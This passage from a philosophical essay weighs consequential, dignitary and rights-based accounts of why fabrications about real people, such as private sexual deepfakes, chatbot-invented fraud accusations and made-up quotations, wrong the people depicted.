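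When a reader disbelieves the accusation, the main concern is the risk that another reader will believe it. Suppose 200 people a year ask the chatbot about the accountant, and it invents the conviction one time in 50. Four people a year then read the accusation, and on the earlier figures 1.2 of them believe it, which costs the accountant $240 a year. The company that runs the chatbot imposes this expected loss whether or not our sceptical reader ever asks. On the consequential account, the accountant can therefore complain about the chatbot's tendency to invent such accusations, but has hardly any complaint about this particular answer. The answer may still do some harm if the reader was looking to hire an accountant.

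De Rossi's example shows that people can agree with a sentence and still not want to say it in public. But the speaker in the flattering quotation has gained from the publicity, so on the consequential account she has no complaint, although the deceived readers do. If she loses her job over the sentence, as in the counterpart case, she has a complaint too.

### Looking for harm in the hidden image

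A defender of the account could accept that the hidden image wrongs nobody. Kirkpatrick, in *Deepfakes at face value*, admits that intuitions about private deepfakes are weaker than those about some other harmless wrongs, and that the two sides have reached a stalemate. Someone who lacks the intuition that the colleague has wronged her can still think that his hobby reflects badly on him. Those who feel that he has wronged her, and want to explain the wrong by harm, have to identify the harm.

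Defenders of the consequential account could count the risk of a leak. Suppose a colleague keeps a hidden deepfake of a woman, and a leak would do her $100,000 of harm. At a 1% chance, the expected harm is $1,000, which is a serious thing to impose on someone without asking. But encryption that lowers the chance to one in a million also lowers the expected harm to ten cents, so the colleague could get rid of nearly all of the wrong by improving his security. The account would also imply that a man who carelessly keeps genuine intimate photographs from his girlfriend on an old phone wrongs her far more than the colleague wrongs the woman in the deepfake, which most people who object to the hidden image would find odd.

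Another option is to judge the general practice. Carl Öhman, who devised the thought experiment behind the case, argues that private deepfake pornography can't be separated from a wider system that degrades women. Kirkpatrick agrees that this explains much about how serious such images are. But he asks us to imagine that the victim is a rich, white, heterosexual Western man. He suspects most people would think the maker wrongs this man too, which the oppression of women can't explain.

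One version of the reply avoids this problem by appealing to a rule, much as Healey does for the nap in a stranger's bed. If people may make sexual deepfakes whenever they are sure that nobody will see them, many will be wrong, and their victims will be harmed. A flat prohibition protects everyone better. This is a good argument for a law or a company policy, because neither legislators nor developers can tell which images will stay hidden. It works less well for a single image that we know will stay hidden. In that case the prohibition protects other people but not the woman depicted, so it is unclear why she is the one with a complaint.

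The most ambitious reply is that people can suffer harm without ever learning of it. Feinberg's definition allows this, since a rumour can ruin someone's reputation before they hear it. Nagel (1970), in *Death*, rejects the saying that what you don't know can't hurt you. It would mean that a man whose friends betray him, ridicule him behind his back and despise him while being polite to his face suffers no misfortune as long as he doesn't find out. Nagel thinks that discovering a betrayal makes us unhappy because being betrayed is already bad. A woman whose colleague is pleasant to her at work but goes home and makes pornography of her seems to be in much the same position as the betrayed man.

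This reply is plausible, but it gives up much of the account's appeal, because the harm no longer consists of lost work, fear or anything else we could add up. Its size is therefore hard to judge. The reply may also imply that private sexual fantasies harm the people they are about. Öhman designed his case to contrast deepfakes with such fantasies, which most people think harm nobody. If an image that the woman never learns of can harm her, a defender has to explain why a fantasy that she never learns of does not.

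Feinberg could help here, because he doesn't think every wish creates an interest. A goal gives someone an interest only if the desire behind it is stable and fairly deep, and the person can reasonably hope to achieve it and influence the result. A wish to stay out of other people's fantasies fails that test, since nobody can do much about what others imagine. But a wish to stay out of perfectly hidden images may fail it for the same reason.

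The defender also has to explain why the image is bad for the woman. If the reason is her colleague's contempt, the explanation is close to the dignitary account. If the reason is that he made a decision that was hers to make, it is close to the rights-based account. We can call either of these a harm, but doing so adds little to the explanation.

### Weighing harm against benefit

The account does much better with fabrications that have some value, because it counts their benefits as well as their harm. Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025) found in *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* that deceptive examples make up only a fraction of political deepfakes. An obvious parody of a politician may reach millions and convince hardly anyone. The experiments suggest it can still do some damage, but the politician will probably survive it, and the public gains from being free to mock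 the powerful. Kirkpatrick likewise credits harm-based accounts with explaining why a clearly marked deepfake that teaches people about deepfakes may be acceptable. If somebody later cuts out the explanation and posts the clip as real, the fault lies with that person.

News reports about fabrications are a similar case. The coverage of Holmen's complaint repeated the false murder story to far more people than ChatGPT had told, but it also told them the story was false, and it put pressure on OpenAI. Because almost no one who saw the coverage believed the story, repeating it did little harm on the consequential account, despite the huge audience. This is much harder to explain if every repetition of a falsehood about someone is a wrong in itself.

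Research can need the same defence. Hameleers and his colleagues made fake videos of two real politicians saying extremist things, and some participants thought less of those politicians for a few days. We now know more about what such videos do and how poorly fact-checks repair the damage. That seems a fair exchange, though it would be harder to defend if the researchers had used a private citizen, because viewers would have no public record to compare with the video.

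The consequential account doesn't restrict which benefits count. Suppose a sexual deepfake does a woman $90,000 of harm and gives a million viewers ten cents' worth of pleasure each. The pleasure adds up to $100,000, so the deepfake is a net benefit. A defender of the account can reply that such videos also frighten other women and encourage imitators, and that the total harm may well exceed the pleasure. But few people would want the verdict to depend on the size of the audience. The natural response is to exclude the viewers' enjoyment because nobody is entitled to enjoy a woman's humiliation, but that reason is no longer about consequences.

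## The dignitary account: how the person is treated

If viewers' pleasure can't help justify a sexual deepfake because nobody is entitled to enjoy a woman's humiliation, then humiliating her must be wrong for some reason other than the balance of harm and benefit. According to the dignitary account, the reason is the attitude people express towards someone when they make or spread a fabrication about that person. How well this explanation works depends on what dignity means, and writers use the word in at least three senses.

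### Worth, standing and self-respect

Immanuel Kant used "dignity" for a worth that every human being has equally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Objectification*, he thought people have this "inner worth" because they can reason about which goals to pursue. On the usual reading, nobody can lose it, even by behaving badly. Dean (2012), in *A Plausible Kantian Argument Against Moralism*, notes that Kant requires us to respect even a vicious man whose deeds have made him unworthy of respect. A deepfake therefore can't lower a woman's dignity in this sense.

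Dignity can also mean social standing, the respect that other people actually give someone, which can fall. An accountant loses standing when clients believe an invented fraud conviction, and the experiments with videos of Pelosi and Buma suggest that a politician can lose some even when viewers doubt the video.

Other writers mean self-respect, which Vasanthakumar (2026) defines in *Repairing Self-Respect* as "a robust appreciation of one's worth". Public Seminar's *Torture and Dignity* (2013) treats self-respect and respect from others as inside and outside views of the same worth, and holds that this worth survives only while both continue. On that view, unlike Kant's, a torturer can destroy a person's dignity. Rao (2011), in *Three Concepts of Dignity*, finds three conceptions of dignity in the decisions of constitutional courts and argues that they often conflict in contentious cases.

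Whether the hidden image wrongs the woman on this account depends on what "dignity" means. Only the maker sees the image, so her standing with other people can't fall, and she never finds out, so her self-respect is safe. Losses of standing and self-respect are also consequences, which the consequential account can already count. To add anything, the dignitary account must take dignity to mean equal worth, and explain how someone can wrong a person by denying a worth that nobody can take away.

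### How an act can deny someone's worth

The philosopher Jean Hampton gave such an explanation in her work on punishment. Gero (2010) sets it out in *Moral Injury and the Puzzle of Immunity-Violation*, using Hampton's example of the Book of Kells, a medieval illuminated manuscript. Because the book is valuable, people ought not to burn it or tear it up. Someone who burns it on purpose disregards what its value requires, and so denies that it has that value.

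Hampton argues that a person's worth entitles them to certain treatment, such as not being spat on. Someone who deliberately disregards that entitlement denies the person's worth. The denial doesn't change the victim's real worth, but it can make the victim seem worth less, and Hampton calls this damage moral injury. She thought punishment could repair it by reasserting the victim's value, and later accepted that other responses could too.

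Social rules let an act carry a message like this. Gero points out that beckoning with the palm up is inoffensive in most of the United States but conveys disrespect in China, so a tourist can be rude without meaning to be. The wider system that Carl Öhman says degrades women may similarly give sexual images of them a meaning that no single maker chose.

Gero also gives an example of moral injury with very little harm. A white farmer spits on a black farmhand and his sons in front of other farmers and farmhands. The victims can wipe off the spit, but the farmer has encouraged everyone watching, and perhaps the victims themselves, to believe that they lack the worth that entitles people to better treatment. A man who sends a sexual deepfake of a colleague around the office does something comparable, even if everyone there knows it is fake.

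On Gero's reading, however, this kind of moral injury is still an effect, because it consists of damage to the acknowledgement of someone's worth. It therefore depends on standing as well as worth, and an image without an audience would hardly cause it. On Elizabeth Anderson and Richard Pildes's theory, as Gero reports it, an act that expresses an inappropriate attitude to a person's worth wrongs that person even if it damages nothing. Such a wrong seems possible without an audience, since a man can express contempt for someone in a diary that he burns the same evening.

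Relying on social rules to determine what conduct expresses is a problem because rules change. Suppose that in ten years most office workers make sexual deepfakes of one another and think it no worse than gossip. If social rules alone determined what the images express, they would no longer express contempt, and the wrong would disappear just as the practice spread. Hampton can avoid this result because she follows the philosopher Paul Grice in holding that conduct can also have a natural meaning, as evidence of something, whatever the local conventions are. A man who makes such an image without asking gives evidence that he doesn't think the woman's agreement matters. New office norms wouldn't change that unless they made it reasonable to assume that she agreed.

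### Kant on defamation

Kant discusses disrespectful talk in the Doctrine of Virtue, part of *The Metaphysics of Morals*. Dean explains that Kant condemns publicly defaming people "even if what is said is true". Kant also thinks we should resist the urge to spy on other people's morals and draw a "veil of benevolence" over their faults. The vice he describes is a taste for exposing people with no particular aim in view, so it doesn't seem to include a newspaper's reporting a fraud trial to warn investors.

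If true disparagement can wrong someone, the wrong doesn't depend on falsehood. Suppose a neighbour, asked when the local bakery opens, adds that the baker was convicted of shoplifting thirty years ago. The conviction is real, but on Kant's view the baker has a complaint. Our accountant, having done nothing wrong, surely has a bigger one, yet the duty not to disparage people doesn't explain what the falsehood adds. It may even make fabrication look like a side issue, because a man who passes round a stolen nude photograph of a woman shows her much the same disrespect as a man who passes round a deepfake.

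Dean is most interested in another of Kant's reasons, which is that harsh judgments of other people get in the way of improving our own character. This may well be true, but it concerns the person who judges, so it doesn't give the baker a complaint. Similarly, the corruption of people who watch a pornographic deepfake doesn't give the woman in it a complaint.

Kant is more useful for distinguishing a hidden image from a private fantasy, which was difficult on the consequential account. The respect he demands is a way of acting, not a feeling, and he admits that we can't always help inwardly looking down on some people. The colleague who makes a deepfake has acted, because he chose the photographs, typed the request and kept the result. This only partly solves the problem, because a deliberate fantasy is also an act, and Kant wants us to avoid habits and attitudes that lead to disrespectful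 conduct.

### Treating a person as a thing

Many writers describe the contempt in sexual deepfakes as objectification, which means treating a person as a thing. Kant thought sex outside monogamous marriage objectified people, and he compared the loved person to a lemon that someone sucks dry and throws away.

Nussbaum (1995), in *Objectification*, distinguishes seven ways of treating a person as a thing: as a tool (instrumentality), as unable to decide for themselves (denial of autonomy), as passive (inertness), as interchangeable with other things (fungibility), as something one may break into (violability), as property (ownership), or as having no feelings that matter (denial of subjectivity). None of these implies any of the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists three more from the philosopher Rae Langton: reducing people to their bodies, reducing them to their appearance, and treating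 them as if they couldn't speak (silencing).

The maker of the hidden image does several of these things. He uses the woman's likeness as a tool for his own pleasure, has her depicted doing whatever he types, and ignores how she would feel about it. Fungibility fits less well because, although any woman's body will do for most of the picture, he wants this colleague's face. Rini and Cohen see virtual domination in the wish to make a specific woman obey.

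He may admire her, but that is no defence. Nussbaum observes that a Monet painting is as much an object as a ballpoint pen, though nobody treats it as interchangeable or thinks it fine to break it up. In Henry James's novel *The Golden Bowl*, Adam Verver and his daughter Maggie see their spouses as priceless antiques they have collected. Nussbaum would call Adam and Maggie evil more readily than any other character in her examples, including a man who sexually assaults a sleeping woman.

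But Nussbaum doesn't think objectification is always wrong. Some forms of it may be harmless, or even a wonderful part of sex, between people who consent and respect each other as equals. A couple might make deepfakes of each other for fun and treat each other as objects for an evening without any contempt. So an image that objectifies someone doesn't necessarily wrong her. That depends on the context, and a large part of the context is whether she agreed.

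The Prindle Institute's *The Wrong of Explicit Simulated Depictions* directly links this wrong to consent. It argues that even when a sexual fake has no material consequences, its maker disrespects the woman by failing to treat her as someone whose decisions about her own body count. The essay says a fake is worse than a fantasy or a nude painting because other people can easily see it and may believe it. Neither reason applies to the hidden image, since nobody else can see it and its only viewer knows it is false.

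### One affront or four

American lawyers have had a similar argument about privacy. Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis (1890), in *The Right to Privacy*, urged courts to protect a right "to be let alone". Seventy years later there were hundreds of conflicting cases, and William Prosser, the leading American scholar of torts (civil wrongs for which people can sue), set out to tidy them up. As Richards and Solove (2010) recount in *Prosser's Privacy Law*, he sorted them into four torts:

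- intruding on someone's seclusion or private affairs
- publicly disclosing embarrassing private facts
- publicly placing someone in a false light
- using someone's name or likeness for one's own advantage

Prosser thought the four privacy torts protected four different interests with almost nothing in common. Bloustein (1964), in *Privacy as an aspect of human dignity*, replied that they all protect human dignity.

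Prosser and Bloustein disagreed about why people can win intrusion cases without having suffered serious mental harm. These verdicts puzzled Prosser, who believed that the intrusion tort protected people from mental distress. An essay in *The internet revolution and Jewish law*, a collection edited by Walter Jacob, explains that the verdicts made sense to Bloustein because he thought the tort protected dignity. On that view, a man who listens at a couple's bedroom wall wrongs them even if they suffer no distress.

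The courts followed Prosser. Richards and Solove report that most judges copied his definitions nearly word for word, and that nobody has added a privacy tort to his list since he died in 1972. They think this left the law without a guiding idea for adapting to new technology. A judge who followed Bloustein could ask whether a sexual deepfake affronts the woman's dignity, but a judge who follows Prosser has to decide which of his torts covers it.

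Bloustein's idea still has supporters. Sugarman and Boucher (2019), in *Re-Imagining the Dignitary Torts*, argue that defamation, invasion of privacy, false imprisonment and several other torts are at their core affronts to dignity. But they describe the injury as emotional distress from an attack on one's dignity. A woman who never learns of a fabricated image of her feels no such distress, so their version would support her claim less well than Bloustein's.

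False light is the one of Prosser's four torts that most obviously concerns fabrication. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1977), an influential summary of American law, sets four conditions for it. The defendant must have publicized something about a person, it must place that person in a false light, the false light must be highly offensive to a reasonable person, and the defendant must have known the matter was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

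A false light claim doesn't require loss of reputation. Suppose an AI-written article falsely reports that a father has forgiven the drunk driver who killed his son. Readers admire him for it, but he could reasonably find the story highly offensive. Defamation law offers him little because his reputation hasn't suffered. False light might help if the publisher knew the story was false or didn't care whether it was.

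Many lawyers dislike the false light tort. Richards and Solove cite a survey by Clark Kelso, who concluded that the tort had "existed only in Prosser's mind". He found just two decisions in which state appeal courts had upheld a plaintiff's victory on false light alone. In 1998 Minnesota's supreme court adopted the other three privacy torts but rejected this one, because it overlapped with defamation and increased the tension with free speech.

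The tort is also unlikely to help in any of our test cases. Nobody publishes the hidden image, the accusation reaches a single reader, and few reasonable people would find the flattering quotation highly offensive. False light doesn't require a damaged reputation, but it protects how a person appears to the public, which is closer to standing than to equal worth.

### The hidden image

If we accept Anderson and Pildes's view, the hidden image wrongs the woman because her colleague has treated her as material for his own use. His encryption makes no difference, since he has treated her this way whether or not anyone ever finds out.

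The account also works well for Kirkpatrick's variation, in which the victim is a rich, white, heterosexual man. He has the same worth as anyone else, so someone who makes a sexual deepfake of him without asking disregards that worth too. A similar image of a woman may express more than that, because people have long used such images against women. We can therefore say that her complaint is usually more serious without denying that he has one.

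Still, this may not persuade someone who doubts that the hidden image wrongs anyone. The doubter can agree that the colleague has a contemptuous attitude and that the image is evidence of it, yet deny that having the attitude, or acting on it in secret, does anything to the woman depicted. Under Anderson and Pildes's principle, it does. But the dispute is over whether a purely private expression of contempt can wrong its target, so appealing to the principle states the conclusion more than it supports it.

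### An accusation without an accuser

The dignitary account has more difficulty explaining why a disbelieved accusation is wrong. If a rival told one sceptical listener that the accountant was a fraudster, the rival would express contempt, and the listener's disbelief wouldn't excuse it. But no rival makes the accusation when an AI hallucinates it, and a company's general carelessness is weak evidence of contempt for this accountant.

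A warning changes the situation because the company then knows about a particular falsehood concerning a particular person. Suppose the accountant sends the company proof in March that there was never any conviction, and the chatbot is still producing the accusation in June. If the company could easily stop the falsehood and doesn't bother, it treats the accountant as someone whose experience needn't count, which is Nussbaum's denial of subjectivity. This is true even if no employee feels contempt. Social rules make some conduct count as ignoring a person, just as they make some gestures rude, and three months' silence after a serious complaint surely counts. We already accept that a company can apologise, so we can also accept that it can express disregard.

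This reply seems right, but it covers only part of the problem. A company that tries hard to remove the accusation and fails has not shown disregard. And before the letter arrives, the accountant has no complaint about disrespect, even if an employer has already read the accusation and believed it. That is awkward for a theory of what is wrong with fabrications, since the accountant may lose a job because of the first false answer. The consequential account explains the wrong at that stage much better.

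False light law draws a similar line, because after a well-documented complaint a company will find it hard to deny that it knew of the falsehood or recklessly disregarded it. Tenzer (2023), in *Defamation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, calls defamation a dignitary tort and is fairly optimistic about plaintiffs' chances of winning such cases. An AI system isn't a legal person, but plaintiffs still have someone to sue because people and companies create the system and users repeat what it produces.

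### Words in someone's mouth

The flattering quotation does not appear to demean anyone. If the wrong lies in treating people as inferior, the person quoted seems to have no complaint.

A defender of the account can appeal to Langton's idea of silencing. Suppose a waiter asks a man what his wife would like to eat, and he orders the fish, which is what she wanted. Both men have still treated her as if she couldn't speak for herself. A journalist who makes up a sentence for a woman he could have phoned does something similar, even if the sentence is wise. As with the Ververs' antiques, someone can think highly of a person and still treat her as an ornament.

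This account works well for a journalist who knowingly invents a quotation, but less well for the Ars Technica reporter and his unchecked paraphrase. If he believed he was quoting Shambaugh, he was trying to let Shambaugh speak for himself and failed. His carelessness may have been blameworthy, but it doesn't express the view that Shambaugh has no voice of his own. So whether the speaker in our test case has a dignitary complaint depends on what the newspaper knew.

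Moreover, the silencing reply may really be about rights. Speechwriters invent sentences for politicians all the time, and this insults no one because the politicians approve the text. If the wife had asked her husband to order for her, he wouldn't have slighted her either. In both cases, the same words would be insulting only without permission. This suggests that putting words in someone's mouth is disrespectful because she had the right to decide what to say.

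Hampton also begins with an entitlement and argues that deliberately disregarding it denies the person's worth. We can't tell which acts deny someone's worth unless we already know what that person is entitled to. The dignitary account therefore can't replace a theory of what people may decide about their own names, faces and words, and in many cases it presupposes one.

That doesn't make the dignitary account redundant. An editor who prints an invented quotation by mistake and one who knows it is invented and says, "Print it, she's nobody," both take the same decision away from the person quoted, but the second also insults her. Kant's example of true disparagement suggests that disrespect can also occur when no such decision is taken away, since the baker has no obvious right to control who mentions a real conviction. But if the person quoted has a complaint against the editor who made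 an honest mistake, it can't be based on contempt. She would need a claim over her own words that holds whatever anyone thinks of her.

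## The rights-based account: control over one's image and identity

A claim over your own words would resemble your claim over your home, which a stranger violates by napping in your bed while you are at the office.

### Why the nap wrongs you

In *Beyond the Harm Principle*, Arthur Ripstein (2006) argues against John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which allows society to use force against someone only to prevent harm to others. Ripstein notes that Mill also called the individual "sovereign" over his own body and mind, and argues that anyone who takes this sovereignty seriously has to give up the harm principle, because it can't account for a familiar class of wrongs. For example, a stranger who sleeps in your bed without permission wrongs you even if he wears a hairnet to protect your pillow, because you are entitled to decide who sleeps there.

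Mill's defenders often appeal to personal sovereignty themselves to settle how the harm principle applies. Critics reply, as *Sovereignty and Consent* (2023) explains, that sovereignty can then suffice on its own, which makes harm superfluous.

Owens uses the term "authority interest" for an interest in deciding what other people may do. It differs from an interest in being liked, because disliking you doesn't in itself wrong you. Kirkpatrick illustrates an authority interest with a promise not to photograph someone. If a friend makes you this promise, you gain a power, because it is then wrong for her to photograph you unless you release her. If having that power matters to you for its own sake, she wrongs you by secretly taking a picture, even if nobody ever looks at it.

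A person's authority over what others do must have limits, or strangers would need your permission for things that have nothing to do with you, such as singing a nursery rhyme. The words of a promise show roughly what it covers, and the house around a bed marks it as private. It is harder to set limits on a right over your face, because hundreds of people see it, remember it and catch it in the background of their holiday photographs. Anyone who defends such a right has to explain where it stops and why it stops there.

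### How other people see you

De Ruiter proposes a right to digital self-representation, under which other people may not manipulate data that represent your face or voice to make highly realistic footage of you that you would object to. She bases this partly on Kant's principle that we must respect people's will and never use them merely as means. But Kant identified a person with the mind, and above all with the will, so his principle doesn't explain why a fake of someone's face is so disturbing.

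For that, she turns to the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who held that people are bodies rather than having them. She also draws on the debate about face transplants, in which one surgeon said that "the human face is you". A woman called Kate, who found herself in a pornographic deepfake, described desperately wanting to say "That's not me!" Other people know us by our faces and voices, so a realistic fake interferes with how a person's identity takes shape among them.

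This argument explains why the right covers realistic footage but not a rude poem. It explains the hidden image less well, because the right as worded forbids making the image, while an argument about how we appear to others mainly explains what is wrong with showing it. De Ruiter says a pornographic deepfake would wrong a woman even if she were the only person to see it, but in our case she doesn't see it either.

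The philosophers Daniel Story and Ryan Jenkins accept a similar limit. According to Kirkpatrick, they defend a right that others not tamper with one's social identity, based on our interest in shaping our own relationships. Your relationships with your doctor and your boss differ partly because you tell your doctor things you wouldn't tell your boss. Someone who circulates a fake of you alters such relationships without asking you. The right covers any deliberately false representation that somebody spreads, including a written one, but not images kept private. Story and Jenkins think it "not obvious" that a man who makes deepfake pornography and keeps it to himself does anything inherently wrong.

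Courts sometimes also distinguish between making an image and sharing it. Sturino (2023), in *Deepfake Technology and Individual Rights*, cites a Quebec case in which a photographer was entitled to photograph a person in public without consent, but not to publish the picture.

### Owning a face

Sturino proposes that people own their likenesses as private property, so an unauthorised deepfake is theft. We already accept that companies can own fictional characters. Disney paid $4 billion for Marvel, presumably in large part for the right to use characters such as Spider-Man. If Disney can own Spider-Man's likeness, it would be strange if people couldn't own theirs, especially since people, unlike Spider-Man, can suffer when somebody misuses their likeness.

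The proposal is attractive because it is simple. Under it, a deepfake is illegitimate if it uses someone's likeness without consent, regardless of what it shows. Sturino contrasts this with defamation, where the content matters a great deal. A deepfake of a man eating beef might ruin his reputation in one religious community and have no effect on it elsewhere. It is also unclear whether a deepfake of a celebrity having ordinary sex with her husband damages her reputation. The property view does not require us to settle such questions.

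American law partly agrees. *Dignity and Deepfakes* (Goodyear, 2026) describes how, a century ago, amateurs with Kodak's portable camera, known as "Kodak fiends", took people's pictures without permission, sometimes catching them undressed, and newspapers printed the results. Today a "right of publicity" gives people varying degrees of control over commercial uses of their name and likeness. In a leading case that Kirkpatrick cites, the Supreme Court sided with a human cannonball whose act a broadcaster had filmed and televised without his permission. The court reasoned partly that performers need a financial incentive to develop their acts. That reasoning is little help to the woman in the hidden image, because she is not selling a performance.

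Sturino considers two objections to treating a face as property. The first is that John Locke based property on labour, and nobody makes their own face. Sturino replies that people exert some control over their appearance, but choices such as a haircut seem a weak basis for owning one's facial features. The second objection concerns identical twins. If one consents to a deepfake and the other refuses, Sturino is inclined to say that the reluctant twin has no claim.

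A further difficulty with treating a likeness as property is that property can be sold. Suppose an actor sells a studio every right in her likeness, and a stranger then makes a sexual deepfake of her. If her likeness is simply property, the stranger has wronged the studio, which could even have sold him a licence. Most people would think he has wronged the actor, so her claim over her own face isn't quite like a company's claim over a character it owns.

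### The forged cheque

Kirkpatrick tests the earlier proposals with a fake that shows nothing false about what its subject has done. In the example, a pornographic actor has performed a scene and agreed to its release. Somebody films a body double repeating the scene frame by frame, then uses AI to give the double the actor's face. The result looks just like the original, so viewers learn nothing about the actor that wasn't already true and public. The actor's social identity is unchanged, but Kirkpatrick thinks the maker has still wronged the actor.

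Kirkpatrick explains why with the example of a forged cheque. Suppose Ann owes Ben £50 and intends to pay. Before she can, Ben steals her chequebook, forges her signature on a cheque for £50 and cashes it. Ben has taken only what he was owed, but he has still wronged Ann, because it was for her to authorise the payment. Kirkpatrick adds that Ben would have wronged her even if he had died in an accident before cashing the cheque. The maker of the copied scene has similarly forged a performance.

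Kirkpatrick calls this kind of wrong "algorithmic conscription", the use of a person's face or voice to fabricate acts the person never chose. The right protects an interest in authorship, which means being the only source of what other people present as your acts. Even someone who cares nothing for their public image has this interest. The right covers fakes that are kept private. It also covers labelled fakes, because admitting to a forgery doesn't make it permissible. The right also explains why consent matters so much. If you agree to a deepfake of yourself, its maker doesn't wrong you, even if it later harms you.

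The cheque analogy is weakest for private images, where Kirkpatrick most needs it. When Ben steals Ann's chequebook, the theft wrongs her before he writes anything. Suppose instead that he copies her signature onto scrap paper at home, to see if he can, and puts it in a drawer. It is hard to believe that this wrongs her. A signature on a cheque matters because banks treat it as an order to pay, and a forger exploits that. Someone who passes off a deepfake as real similarly exploits people's habit of treating video as a record of what someone did. But the maker of the hidden image exploits no such habit, because he is its only viewer and knows that the person it depicts did none of it.

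Because of the stalemate over private deepfakes, Kirkpatrick offers his account only to people who already think that such images wrong someone. A theory of rape can start from wider agreement, since almost everyone accepts that a man who rapes an unconscious woman gravely wrongs her, even if she never finds out and suffers no injury.

### Drawings, satire and biographies

A right over one's likeness could forbid too much. Kirkpatrick lists four uses of a person's image that seem to need no permission: showing a hairdresser a stranger's photograph, painting a celebrity in oils, drawing a crude cartoon of a politician, and using a yearbook picture for a private sexual fantasy. He argues that the fantasy is permissible because it creates nothing outside the viewer's head. He allows the others because they involve depiction, in which someone interprets the subject through their own skill and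 perception. A deepfake, by contrast, is a simulation, in which software processes the subject's features to produce an act that appears to be theirs.

This separates deepfakes from fantasies fairly well, but less well from other pictures. Suppose the colleague spends three months painting a nude of the woman that nobody could tell from a photograph. He has interpreted her by hand, so the painting doesn't violate Kirkpatrick's right, though she would hardly care whether he used a brush or a computer. Kirkpatrick also cites the singer Tom Waits's legal victory over the snack company Frito-Lay, which had used a human imitator of his voice in an advertisement, but no software had processed Waits's voice. Conversely, a cartoonist who asks an image generator for the prime minister as a screaming baby has software process a real face, yet the result is the kind of cartoon that newspapers have always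 printed.

Kirkpatrick could reply that nobody takes the baby in the cartoon for the prime minister's own performance. That is a sensible test, but it shifts the question from how the maker produced the picture to what the maker presents it as. Under the new test, the cartoon is acceptable, and the painting is wrong if the painter passes it off as a photograph. But people present things to an audience, and the hidden image has none except its maker. Kirkpatrick insists that the wrong doesn't depend on whether a viewer might be misled, so he can't rely on this test alone.

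Flattery and Miller (2024), in *Deepfakes and Dishonesty*, offer a similar test for dishonesty. People act dishonestly when they intentionally distort the facts as they see them in a "factual context", where they believe that the facts matter and that many people will expect them. Readers of historical novels and viewers of superhero films expect some invention. By the same reasoning, most satire should not count as dishonest. A sexual deepfake on a website that tells visitors all its videos are fake would not count as dishonest either, but Flattery and Miller accept that an honest act can still be wrong.

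Biographical films are a particular problem for the property view. Sturino rejects a privacy right based on how violated people feel, because the subject of an unflattering film may feel more violated than the victim of a deepfake, and such a right could lead to censorship of legitimate films. But a property right could restrict the same films, since an actor who plays a real person in convincing make-up also uses that person's likeness, often without consent. Sturino allows an exception when publishing someone's likeness is vital to the public interest, as when the police are looking for a violent attacker, but few films meet that standard. Sturino could confine the right to deepfakes, but would then have to explain why owning a likeness gives control over one way of copying it and not another. Benjamin Sheffner, in Columbia Law School's symposium issue *Deepfakes*, also describes the rapid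 spread of likeness rules from merchandise to films as "potentially worrisome".

De Ruiter's right does not cover novels or ordinary acting, because they don't manipulate digital recordings of anyone. It does cover deepfakes of historical figures in films and museums, and de Ruiter would ask the next of kin for permission to make them. Salvador Dalí had no surviving relatives, so a museum in Florida got permission from the Dalí Foundation before using a deepfake of him to greet visitors. The actor Robin Williams left instructions in his will against commercial use of his image and voice for 25 years. *Promising for patients or deeply disturbing?* applies de Ruiter's test to therapy in which grieving patients talk to a deepfake of someone who has died. The paper would allow the therapy when it clearly benefits the patient, unless the dead person objected while alive.

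Some of these difficulties are less serious if the right comes in degrees. Young (2026), in *"Hollow Pursuits" and the Right Not to Be Simulated*, proposes a right against interactive copies of real people, such as John's digital duplicate of his former partner Abigail. The right is presumptive, so other interests can outweigh it, including those of satirists and biographical filmmakers. It is stronger when the copy closely resembles one person, or when its maker keeps, shares or sells it. A right of this kind is more plausible than a flat ban, but applying it requires the case-by-case judgment that Sturino hoped to avoid.

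### Is a likeness yours to control?

A more radical critic denies that a likeness belongs to the person. De Ruiter herself quotes the philosopher Andrew Edgar, who observes that other people interpret our bodies and give them a meaning that "may be beyond my control". If other people help to make your social identity, giving you a veto over their contribution is odd. Your face is also in their memories and on their phones, so your right to control it limits what they may do with their own things.

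The critic can add that copying your likeness takes nothing from you. Someone has to be in charge of a bed because two people can't both use it exactly as they like, but any number of people can use a picture of your face without getting in your way. On this view, people need protection against harm, deception and insult, and a separate right over likeness would add only a power to suppress pictures they dislike.

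Much of this is right, and it counts heavily against treating a face like a bed, but it doesn't refute the narrower claims. De Ruiter agrees that people aren't entitled to full control over how others represent them. The point about copying doesn't refute Kirkpatrick's argument about authorship either. However many pictures of you exist, only you can perform your own acts, and someone who presents an invented act as yours claims an authority that no one else can have. This reply works better for fakes that are shown to others than for fakes that are kept private.

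De Ruiter defends rights over likeness and calls deepfakes "morally suspect", but argues that they are not wrong as such. They don't always deceive, because deception requires someone to believe something false. They may weaken trust in recordings, but we don't call the technology behind online banking immoral because it exposes people to theft. She also compares deepfake technology to chainsaws, which can do great harm, though she concedes that chainsaws have an innocent main purpose, while deepfake technology is for making fakes. Deepfakes differ from other convincing fictions, such as films and video games, because people can use them to show others doing things they wouldn't want to be shown doing. With the person's agreement, the technology can recreate the voice of someone who can no longer speak. In a documentary about the persecution of gay people in Chechnya, it let witnesses testify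 behind invented faces.

Making a fake can be wrong even when the person depicted consents. De Ruiter imagines an extremist politician who agrees to a fake recording of himself making inflammatory remarks about a minority. The recording is recognisably fake, so he can disown it, but his team hopes it will raise ethnic tensions and win votes. The recording may well wrong members of the minority, but it doesn't violate the politician's right over his own voice.

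### A false sentence without a face or voice

The accusation against the accountant doesn't use a face or voice, so most of these rights don't cover it. The limits of these rights can seem less clear when text and image appear together. *A face of one's own* describes a widely shared picture that combined a portrait of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, with a fake quotation about a beef ban in India. A right over his image might let him object to the use of the portrait. But the quotation would have misrepresented him just as much without the portrait.

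The interest in authorship that Kirkpatrick describes extends further than his right over faces and voices. If you should be the only source of acts that others present as yours, that plausibly includes speech, whether the fake is a recording or a printed quotation. But not every false report about you necessarily violates this interest. A quotation presents words as the speaker's own, whereas "the accountant was convicted of fraud" is plainly someone else's statement about the accountant. If every mistaken report of what people have done violated the interest in authorship, a neighbour who misremembered who won a quiz would violate the real winner's, which is implausible.

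Story and Jenkins's right covers text, so it would give the accountant a complaint against a rival who deliberately spread the false claim of fraud. It doesn't cover a hallucination, because nobody intends the falsehood. For that, the accountant would need a different kind of right, such as the right to accurate personal data in European data protection law.

### The three cases

The table shows whether each right, as its defenders present it, gives the person a complaint.

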